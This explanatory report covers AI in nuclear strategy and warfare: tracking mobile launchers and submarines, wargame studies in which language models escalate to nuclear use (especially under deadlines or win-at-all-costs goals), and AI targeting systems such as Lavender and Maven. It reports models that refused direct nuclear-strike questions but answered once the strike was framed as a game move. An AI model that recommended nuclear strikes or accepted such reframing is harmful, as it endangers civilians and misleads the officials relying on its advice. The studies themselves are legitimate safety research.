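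AI could keep that area small by combining clues that mean little separately. A satellite might photograph an open garage, a radar satellite might detect a convoy through cloud, and a receiver might pick up a burst of radio traffic nearby. Software could compare these reports with maps and past movements, rule out roads the launcher couldn't have reached, and suggest where to point the next sensor. People have done this work for decades, but they can't search thousands of images every few minutes.

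In the late 1980s, an American project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombers to attack Soviet mobile missiles. Geist and Lohn thought that later advances in image recognition might make this kind of tracking practical, but they stressed its limits. Even an attacker who knew exactly where a launcher was would need several nuclear warheads to be confident of destroying it, because the launcher could drive away during the missile's ten-minute flight. One or two nuclear cruise missiles launched from nearby might be enough. Even conventional weapons might work if launched from a few minutes away, and a threat to use them would be easier to believe.

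A country can feel threatened without knowing that its rival can find its nuclear launchers. Geist and Lohn suggest that a tracking system that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that does, since neither side can be sure of the outcome. Suppose a country has 40 launchers and expects 15 to survive an attack. If it hears that a rival's AI has become much better at finding them, it may fear that only two would survive. It can't check because the rival keeps the system secret, so it has strong reason to assume the worst.

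A country that fears AI could track its mobile missile launchers could build more missiles, or send the launchers out of their garages at the first sign of trouble. Dispersal makes them safer, but from outside it looks much like preparation for an attack. The country could also plan to launch as soon as sensors detect incoming missiles, so that fewer weapons would need to survive a strike. The tracking system would then have made every false alarm more dangerous, even if nobody ever used it.

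Russia may have moved somewhat in this direction. Geist and Lohn linked its renewed investment in large silo-based missiles to fears about the survival of its mobile ones, and thought the investment suggested a policy of launching during an attack. Podvig notes that Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use if Russia has reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against it or its allies, and that a 2024 amendment added mass launches of other air and space weapons. He cautions that the wording may be meant to keep an attacker guessing, and thinks Russia probably still follows its older practice of waiting for explosions before retaliating. Russian fear of American technology also began long before recent advances in AI, so AI can't be the main explanation.

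### Why submarines are harder to find

Submarines on patrol are harder to find than mobile launchers, which leave evidence that satellites can see. Water blocks light and most radio waves within a short distance, so navies mainly have to listen for submarines. AI could help by picking out faint engine noise from the sounds of waves, whales and cargo ships, and by combining recordings from many underwater microphones. Large numbers of unmanned vessels could carry the microphones to places crewed ships rarely visit.

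Experts in the RAND workshops disagreed about whether AI would make it possible to find hidden nuclear forces by 2040. The sceptics argued that even advanced AI would have too little data and couldn't tell real targets from decoys. This objection is especially strong under water, because software can't recover a sound that never reached a microphone. AI has advanced enormously since the workshops, but the size and opacity of the oceans still limit what sensors can detect.

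False alarms are a problem here too. Suppose one submarine is somewhere in a search area of 10 million square kilometres, divided into a million equal squares. If the software wrongly reports a submarine in only 1 in every 1,000 empty squares, the navy will have about 1,000 false contacts to investigate along with the real one, and the submarine will keep moving while the navy investigates.

An attacker would also have to find every submarine at about the same time. If four were at sea and the attacker had an independent 90% chance of finding and destroying each, there would still be a 34% chance that at least one survived and could retaliate. A single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities, so a rational leader would hardly accept those odds. A country with only one submarine at sea would have much more to fear from a breakthrough in detection.

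Some AI researchers at the workshops thought that methods of hiding nuclear weapons would improve as fast as methods of finding them, because software is easy to fool. A state that trusts its decoys may feel less pressure to launch early. But an enemy may not know that its tracking system has failed, and could attack, wrongly expecting to succeed.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service damaged part of Russia's nuclear-capable force with small drones launched from lorries parked near Russian air bases. Some of the bases were thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said that it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft, including bombers that can carry nuclear cruise missiles and that Russia had been using for conventional attacks on Ukrainian cities. American officials estimated that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10.

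AI played a supporting role. Remote pilots flew the drones, and the security service said software could take over and follow a planned route if a drone lost its signal. Ukraine could find the bombers without AI because large aircraft parked in the open at known bases are visible on commercial satellite images.

Russia called the attack terrorism, and President Vladimir Putin told President Donald Trump that he would have to respond. On 6 June Russia fired more than 400 drones and 40 missiles at Ukraine in what it called retaliation. It didn't use nuclear weapons, although its doctrine allows for their use after an attack on military sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response.

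The attack fits RAND's finding that conventional weapons become a threat to nuclear forces when they start close to their targets. Geist and Lohn had suggested verifiable agreements to keep such weapons a certain distance from mobile launchers. Such an agreement would be much harder to apply to lorries carrying hidden drones than to cruise missiles on ships or at bases.

The attack does not show that AI can now disarm a nuclear power, because Russia still had launchers that can hide in forests and submarines at sea, which are far harder to find than parked bombers. Russia's restraint is also weak evidence of how a nuclear power would respond in other cases. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to fear that the drones were clearing the way for a nuclear strike. The same attack by the United States during a crisis could have looked like the start of a nuclear strike.

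### When better intelligence reassures

The sensors that threaten a country's launchers can also reassure its rival. Suppose two countries are in a dispute and one hears a rumour that the other is about to attack. If its satellites and software show that the other side's launchers are still in their garages, its leaders can wait. With poor intelligence, they might put their own forces on alert, which would give the other side a reason to worry.

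Geist and Lohn argue that better intelligence could lower the risk of war by making it harder to prepare an attack in secret. Governments that felt safer could manage with smaller arsenals, which might reassure their rivals. Convincing evidence that nobody is preparing to attack also lowers the prior probability that an alarm is real, which gives officers a better reason to doubt it.

But Geist and Lohn say this outcome depends on demanding conditions. Both sides would need similar access to good intelligence, because a country that was being watched but couldn't watch its rival would feel more exposed. The rivals would also have to actually be peaceful, and officials would have to be right to trust their systems. Otherwise, a government might rely on a mistaken forecast that its opponent would back down, and take a risk that it might have avoided if it had been less certain.

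Geist and Lohn also discuss a more radical idea, which is for a country to give its adversary a copy of the software it uses for advice on escalation. The adversary could then see which actions would provoke a response and avoid them, making it less likely to start a war by mistake. But it could also act just short of provoking a response, or look for ways to trick the program. They call the idea highly optimistic, though they point out that a secure system should be able to withstand an enemy obtaining a copy anyway.

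Most rival states are far from having equally good intelligence that both sides trust. The United States has far more satellites than Pakistan or North Korea, and software that shows American officials that a launcher hasn't moved also gives them its location for targeting. Some workshop participants therefore thought that arms control might work better if it monitored and limited the sensor platforms rather than the AI. Inspectors can count aircraft and ships, but a government can use the same program to help verify a treaty and to help plan an attack.

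## What do language models recommend in simulated nuclear crises?

Leaders usually receive intelligence as a briefing, and national security staff have begun to use *language models*, AI systems that are trained on text and can answer questions and, as agents, carry out tasks. The nuclear powers' pledges of human control still allow a model to draft the assessment and the list of options that a leader receives.

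Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, imagine an officer at US European Command who gives a model reports of Russian troop movements and asks it how to deter an attack. If the model favours force, the general who reads its recommendations may mistake that bias for professional opinion. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could also amplify leaders' own blind spots and overwhelm them with information during a crisis.

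Researchers invent nuclear crises and record what language models choose, because nobody can observe models advising a president through a real one. The results range from almost no nuclear use to nuclear use in nearly every game.

### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of one model play eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The countries tended to start arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive model, GPT-4-Base, was the only one without reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of training that rewards answers people prefer. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues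 compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China that included no nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed considerably, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario shifted the models' answers.

The Decoder reports that Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, who worked on both studies, told Politico that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", the Cold War bomber commander. She suspected that the training data was the cause, since people write more about conflicts that escalate than about those that die down.

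### Payne's tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a much longer contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each model had 14 plays, counting both sides of its game against itself.

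In each turn, the model first reflected on the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility. It then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it chose a signal (what it would announce) and an action (what it would do), which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's current choice.

The models chose from 30 actions. Eight were concessions, one returned all forces to their starting positions, and 21 were escalations, ranging from a diplomatic protest to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A threat to destroy cities counted for much less until someone had used a nuclear weapon, so a player whose threats were failing had a reason to use one.

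| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays with nuclear signalling or more | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Plays with tactical nuclear use or more | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Plays with a threat to destroy cities or more | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Plays reaching full-scale nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins against rivals, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against rivals, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

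In the second row, Payne counts every action at or above a limited nuclear strike on the game's scale. This includes threats to destroy cities, which sit higher on the scale although they destroy nothing, and actions that the game itself made more extreme by accident. If any play reached that level only through such a threat or accident, the true rate of deliberate nuclear use is somewhat lower.

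There is similar confusion about the study's best-known figure, 95%. The paper reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, by the same generous count. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), describes the 95% as threats. The two may be describing different results, because the paper also reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games.

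No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was returning to starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", but the scenarios gave the players reasons not to back down. In one, allies would defect if a player looked weak, and in another, defeat would mean the execution or imprisonment of the player's leaders. A human player with the same briefing might not have conceded much either.

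### GPT-5.2 and the deadline

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it usually held back, and it lost every game against a rival model. When it played itself, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Only one of its six plays without a deadline crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use, but all eight of its plays with a deadline did. In a contest over mineral deposits, its side was behind on the last turn, and its stated reason for a nuclear strike was that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

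Payne suggests that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that the certainty of defeat could override. That fits the results, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it. The deadline may not be the only cause, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios from the games without them, and some had higher stakes. One included the statement that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and a call for decisive nuclear action. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate them.

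GPT-5.2 reached full-scale nuclear war twice, both times because of a rule that simulated accidents. Whenever a player took a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. In one game GPT-5.2 chose the option one step below full-scale war, a final warning before a strategic strike. In the other it chose the option three steps below, several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned both into attacks on cities. Several footnotes in the paper wrongly say that GPT-5.2 chose full-scale war, although the main text explains the accidents. Only Gemini chose full-scale war deliberately, on the fourth turn of the scenario that rewarded striking first.

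Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Only the affected player learned that the escalation was unintended. It could have announced this, but no player did, and opponents treated the accidents as evidence of aggression. During the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers compared the warning with other sensors and found the fault. Payne's players had no second source to check, so the game tested how models interpret an ambiguous attack more than how they would investigate one.

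### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues asked models for advice instead of having them play out a conflict. Their benchmark, which CSIS built with Scale AI, contains 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. Of these, 76 concern escalation, and the rest cover arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to stop another state from building them. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country being advised and adding sentences about the danger. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

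For each escalation prompt, a model chose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The two nuclear options together made up 8% to 23% of each model's answers, with two Chinese models, ERNIE and GLM, at the low and high ends respectively. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Claude never chose nuclear use. Gemini chose it most often, in 1.9% of answers, but also chose no escalation more often than any other model.

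Averages like these don't show how much the answers varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, and the figure ranged from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, but this probably explains little of the variation, because the models showed only a slight preference for particular positions on the escalation questions.

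A model can give different answers to the same prompt, which matters to an officer who asks only once. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of recommending a nuclear threat each time it receives a certain prompt. An officer who asks once has an 80% chance of not seeing that recommendation, and one who asks five times still has a 33% chance of never seeing it. If the recommendation does appear, it will come with a fluent explanation, and nothing on the screen will show that the model would probably advise something else if asked again.

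In otherwise identical scenarios, models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this variation may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in a sample of answers that researchers read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But models may also have absorbed a stereotype of North Korea as reckless, and the benchmark can't distinguish stereotype from knowledge of doctrine.

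Pressure in the wording had a smaller effect. The researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. These additions raised the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but made no statistically significant difference for the other five models.

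Restraint in a crisis also did not predict restraint on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Every model advised against a country building nuclear weapons at least 99% of the time. A defence ministry that tested a model only on crises would therefore learn little about how it might advise on a treaty.

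### Why the two studies differ so much

Part of the gap arises because Payne's percentages record whether a model crossed a threshold at any point in a game, while the benchmark's percentages describe single answers. His games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had an independent 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would use them at least once in about 26% of games of that length, which is still far below Payne's 64% to 86%.

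The rest probably comes from what the models had to do. Payne's players faced an opponent who could exploit restraint. They also remembered earlier betrayals and could lose. In the benchmark, nothing happened after the answer, so a model that advised against escalation never saw an enemy take advantage of it.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, varied the goal of AI players leading two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided war again after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. Because League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and also let the players write their own moves instead of picking from a menu,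 they don't claim to know which difference from Payne's game mattered.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) makes the role of the goal clearer. Like the benchmark, its experiment asked a model for one piece of advice. But the prompt presented the crisis as a strategy game and said that the model's leaders expected it to win. It described an enemy that had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate, and it didn't mention civilians. Under the game's rules, launching a nuclear strike would guarantee victory with no downside. Touchent ran each version 30 times for each of nine models.

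GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, so its results can be set side by side:

| Task | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Benchmark: advise a country in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne: lead a country, no deadline | 1 of 6 plays |
| Payne: lead a country, with a deadline | 8 of 8 plays |
| Touchent: advise a country that must win, in English | 100% of runs |

The rows for Payne's games use his broad count, which includes threats to destroy cities. Even so, the same model almost never used nuclear weapons in one test and always used them in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar shift, choosing nuclear use in 1.9% of its benchmark answers. In Touchent's game, it launched in every English run when its side was losing or level, and in 53% of runs when its side had nearly won.

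Touchent's models were advisers too, so an advisory role doesn't by itself make a model restrained. A goal of winning, with no stated penalty for killing people, seems to matter more. Touchent also removed any risk of retaliation, which should make a strike more tempting to any player who cares only about the score. Several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike, but they all engaged once he presented it as a move in a game.

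This is worrying for real military staffs because orders normally state an objective. A commander who asks a model how to stop an enemy from taking a city has given it a goal, but may not mention the harms to avoid because any human officer would take them for granted.

### Can users make a model less aggressive?

Elbaum and Panter argue that warnings about these models are overblown, because users can reduce escalation without technical skill. They repeated the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and changed either its *temperature* or its instructions.

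Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and lowering it makes the most likely word even more likely. Suppose, to simplify, that a model has a 60% chance of writing "negotiate", a 30% chance of "blockade" and a 10% chance of "strike" at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature squares each probability and then rescales them to add up to 100%, so the chances become 78%, 20% and 2%.

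| Change to the game | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature of 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance aims against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Each row is an average of ten games. In the unaltered version, the countries took about six nuclear actions across all ten games. They took none when instructed to consider de-escalation. The countries still escalated over the 14 days under every setting, though less.

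Adding a sentence or two of text had these large effects, and a military staff could make such changes immediately. But a lower temperature helps only if the model's most likely choice is a restrained one. If "strike" had been the option that started at 60%, halving the temperature would have raised it to 78%. Lower temperature also makes a model repeat the same answer, which can look like confidence. An officer who received that answer five times might trust it more, although the setting had only made other answers less likely to appear.

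Telling a model to reason more doesn't reliably reduce escalation either. When Touchent instructed Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write out all its analysis in English, its launch rate in the game it was already winning rose from 40% to 93%. Elbaum and Panter's instructions probably worked because they directed the model towards risk and de-escalation. An instruction to find the winning move could increase escalation just as much.

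Touchent's main finding was that language affects whether the model launches. When told to write out the same analysis in Japanese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 37% of runs with an English prompt and 7% with a Japanese prompt. The Japanese answers often mentioned a moral cost or millions of lives, neither of which appeared in the prompt. In English, the model launched in one of the 13 runs where it used moral language and 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Touchent suspects that Japanese texts carry associations from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though the models almost never named either city.

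Switching to Japanese is an unreliable safeguard. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and three other models launched in nearly every condition in every language, so the switch helped only some of the models that already hesitated in English. It also shows that the restraint can be shallow, since a general would expect the same advice in any language.

Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A model that always recommends waiting would score well on their scale but give poor advice to a country under invasion. They also tested only one model, much smaller than those a government would probably buy. Their results support setting up these systems with care, but don't show that careful users have solved the problem.

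### What the games leave out

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested human players. Payne contrasts his models' behaviour with the record since 1945, in which no leader has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis. But people take risks in games that they wouldn't take in office, so a fairer comparison would have officers play his 21 games with the same briefings and scoring. Jensen and colleagues left out a human group because experts disagree so sharply that a fair sample would have to be large. Of the studies here, only Lamparth and colleagues' compared models directly with people, and it used older models and involved no nuclear weapons.

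Panda and Reddie, in an essay for War on the Rocks, doubt that models can replace people in wargames at all. They value wargames as a record of how people with different careers, cultures and beliefs make decisions under pressure, which a game between two programs can't provide. League and Dawson reply that human games also have serious faults. Organisers can rarely run enough repetitions to separate a pattern from luck, and players who have come to play tend to act when a real leader might wait. AI players can repeat a game hundreds of times, which makes them good for finding out which rule changes cause escalation, but their results can't show that a president would react the same way.

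The answer options also affect the results. The benchmark's escalation questions offered one peaceful choice and four forms of threat or force. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models picked it in 19% of answers to escalation questions and 39% of answers to other questions. Most of the alternatives they proposed resembled an existing option with conditions attached, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. On arms control, models rejected the choice between cooperating and refusing in 14 of 24 answers, and proposed conditional cooperation each time. Some of the models' apparent hostility to treaties may therefore result from the limited options they were given.

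Other simulations have produced milder results than Payne's. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes AI simulations in which nuclear use was usually limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or hard bargaining. This partly agrees with Payne's results, in which models readily used tactical nuclear weapons but seldom escalated to all-out nuclear war. These findings are only moderately reassuring, because a limited nuclear strike would still kill many people and the other side might not limit its response.

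AI companies have also replaced the models in these studies. Touchent ran his tests on 1 March 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and version 5.5 was out by November. Newer models are more capable but not necessarily more restrained, since a better strategist may pursue whatever goal it receives more effectively. A government would also connect a model to its own documents and instructions, and Jensen and colleagues advise testing that complete system separately.

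The tests on the latest models are informal so far. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, an article on a personal website, Fitoussi (2026) posed several crises to late-2026 models. In one, a country could save 1,000 of its own civilians only by destroying a missile battery, and the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, 13 when they were French and 27 when they were Chinese or Iranian. In a confrontation between China and the United States, it struck 10 times out of 12 when it played the United States and never when it played China.

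The strike on the battery wasn't nuclear, and Fitoussi found no such pattern in the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and a weaker one in Haiku 5.5. Still, the result resembles the benchmark's finding that a country's name can change the advice, and differences in nuclear doctrine can't explain it here. Military staff could test a model for this fault before relying on it by giving it an invented crisis, then swapping the two countries' names and asking again.

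## How does AI choose targets in current wars?

Armies already use software to choose targets. In Gaza and Iran, targeting decision-support systems have given officers lists of people or buildings to attack, and a person formally approves each strike. In Ukraine, drones carry recognition software that can keep following a target after the drone loses contact with its pilot, and a few drones may be able to find targets on their own.

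### From raw data to a list

A targeting system begins by combining data from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that the main American system, the Maven Smart System, takes in radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications. Software matches the reports by place and time, so that a photograph of a lorry, a radio signal from the same yard and an old database entry become one record. This step, called data fusion, saves analysts much searching, but it can also make an old entry look as reliable as a new one, since both appear as the same kind of symbol on the map.

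The software then compares each record with known targets. Suppose engineers give it 200 buildings that analysts have labelled as weapons stores and several thousand labelled as ordinary. It learns which features tend to go with weapons stores, such as lorries that come only at night, and scores every other building on how closely it resembles a weapons store. A score of 80 out of 100 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance that the building is one. To establish that, engineers would have to find out what many of the scored buildings contained, and in a war soldiers often can't visit the buildings they have bombed.

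Someone also has to set a threshold, the score at which a building goes on the list. In this invented example, the software scores 10,000 buildings, of which 500 are military:

| Threshold | Military buildings listed | Military buildings missed | Civilian buildings listed | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 250 | 250 | 19 | 7% |
| 70 | 400 | 100 | 95 | 19% |
| 50 | 475 | 25 | 475 | 50% |

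Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 adds 75 military buildings and 380 civilian ones to the list, so 84% of the new entries are wrong. A commander who demands more targets can get them this way without any new intelligence, and the officers who receive the longer list may not know why it grew.

The right threshold depends on what the army will do with the list. A low threshold makes sense for deciding where to send a surveillance drone, because a false lead wastes only an hour of flying. For bombing, whoever sets the threshold is making a judgement that mathematics can't settle, about how many civilian buildings it is acceptable to hit for each weapons store destroyed.

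### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's military has used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures for attack in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine produced 100 a day during the 2021 war.

Lavender is an Israeli military system that identifies people as possible targets. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It was trained on data about known militants, and frequently changing phones or sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant could raise a person's rating. Early in the war, it marked as many as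 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. It then allowed wide use of the lists, and some officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted them when a target entered his family's home, where the air force could bomb him. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander.

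If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though the army didn't attack everyone on it. That figure depends on whom the army counted as a militant. One officer said the number of names changed with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative, and another said the training data had included civil defence workers. If the training labels are too broad, a system can match them 90% of the time and still be wrong more than 10% of the time.

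The number of civilian deaths a military accepts per strike may matter more than the error rate. Suppose 100 strikes on homes each kill the marked man and five civilians. With a 10% error rate, 510 civilians die, because 10 of the marked men were civilians too. If Lavender made no errors, 500 would still die.

The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said that the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts examine each target independently. But The Guardian reported that in a 2023 lecture the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had described a tool that started from known militants, ranked other people by how closely they resembled those militants, and applied a threshold. He also stressed that people made the decisions. The military may be distinguishing between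 identifying a militant and giving an analyst a ranked list of suspects, but that distinction is real only if the analyst does much more than accept the ranking.

Later reporting supports part of Abraham's account. A New York Times investigation in December 2024 found that on the first day of the war the military had authorised officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike on a wide range of targets. The military acknowledged changing its rules but said its conduct remained lawful. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. Named fighters would therefore make up about 17% of the dead, although the share of fighters would be higher if it included those the army hadn't identified. The military disputed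 the figures.

This evidence does not separate AI's effect from other causes. The death toll includes every kind of fighting, and a commander could accept 20 civilian deaths per strike using a handwritten list of targets. No outside investigator has examined Lavender, so the evidence for its error rate and the 20-second reviews is the officers' testimony. The argument that AI mattered is that it supplied enough names for commanders to apply a permissive rule thousands of times.

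### Maven in the Iran war

The technology company Palantir has turned Maven from a tool for searching drone footage into a much broader targeting system. According to Klare, a commander can use it to list radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers and rank them by importance. It identifies the unit best placed to attack each target and suggests a direction of attack and a weapon. After a strike, it can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Anthropic's language model Claude became part of the system in late 2024. CSIS reported that in March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's plans.

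The war with Iran began on 28 February. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, according to O'Connor's (2026) Newsweek article, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Those totals don't show how many targets AI found. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that the United States had spent decades preparing target lists for a war with Iran, and that planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. People familiar with the planning told the Post that Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign as head of US Central Command, said that AI had cut some tasks from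 hours or days to seconds. He also said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

Speed had clear military value because it gave Iran less time to move its weapons or repair its defences between attacks, but it didn't win the war. O'Connor cites an Axios report that Cooper had told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". An army that is running out of targets also has a reason to lower its threshold for choosing new ones, although there is no public evidence that Central Command did so.

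### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while teachers were calling parents to pick up their children. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. Airwars estimates that 157 to 168 people died. Iranian state media gave several higher figures, including at least 175.

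The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but by 2016 it had its own entrances and a wall separated it from the base. The legal website Just Security describes a sports field painted on the asphalt, blue and pink walls, and a school website that had been online for years. Yet the Defense Intelligence Agency, which keeps the Pentagon's database of potential targets, still classed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly used that entry to produce coordinates for the strike without checking it against recent images.

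Several people had a chance to catch the mistake. A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as 2019, but the information didn't reach the staff who developed targets. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the military had nevertheless kept revalidating the school as a target. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the target-development software also contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Sources told CNN's Cohen that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

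The Pentagon had also weakened a separate safeguard, its "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. A civilian-protection office had been working to update the lists, but Wes Bryant, who used to work there, told the Associated Press that this work stopped when Hegseth shrank the office.

AI's contribution is much less clear. O'Connor repeats media reports that blamed over-reliance on AI as well as the old intelligence and ignored warnings, but doesn't explain how the over-reliance led to the strike. Klare reports a preliminary military assessment that the school was on an AI-generated list that people hadn't supervised adequately. He also calls AI's role unclear and cites officials who thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A former senior defence official told the Post that he would be surprised if the building hadn't been on a target list before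 Maven was involved.

The companies have said little to settle the matter. Palantir maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, 2026). The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Identifying points of interest can still affect which buildings an officer looks at first.

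The false label was years old, so the same strike could have happened without AI. AI may still have made it more likely by helping commanders work through the list faster than analysts could recheck it. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the number of targets could have overwhelmed the intelligence staff. But software might also have prevented the strike by comparing every old entry with recent satellite images and flagging the sports field, as long as somebody then had to act on the flag, since the commanders had ignored simpler warnings.

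A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher judgement in September 2026, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission said American forces had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. It considered this reckless because the forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reported that the mission also concluded the school was the intended point of impact, and so was not hit by a missile that missed the base. The White House rejected the findings.

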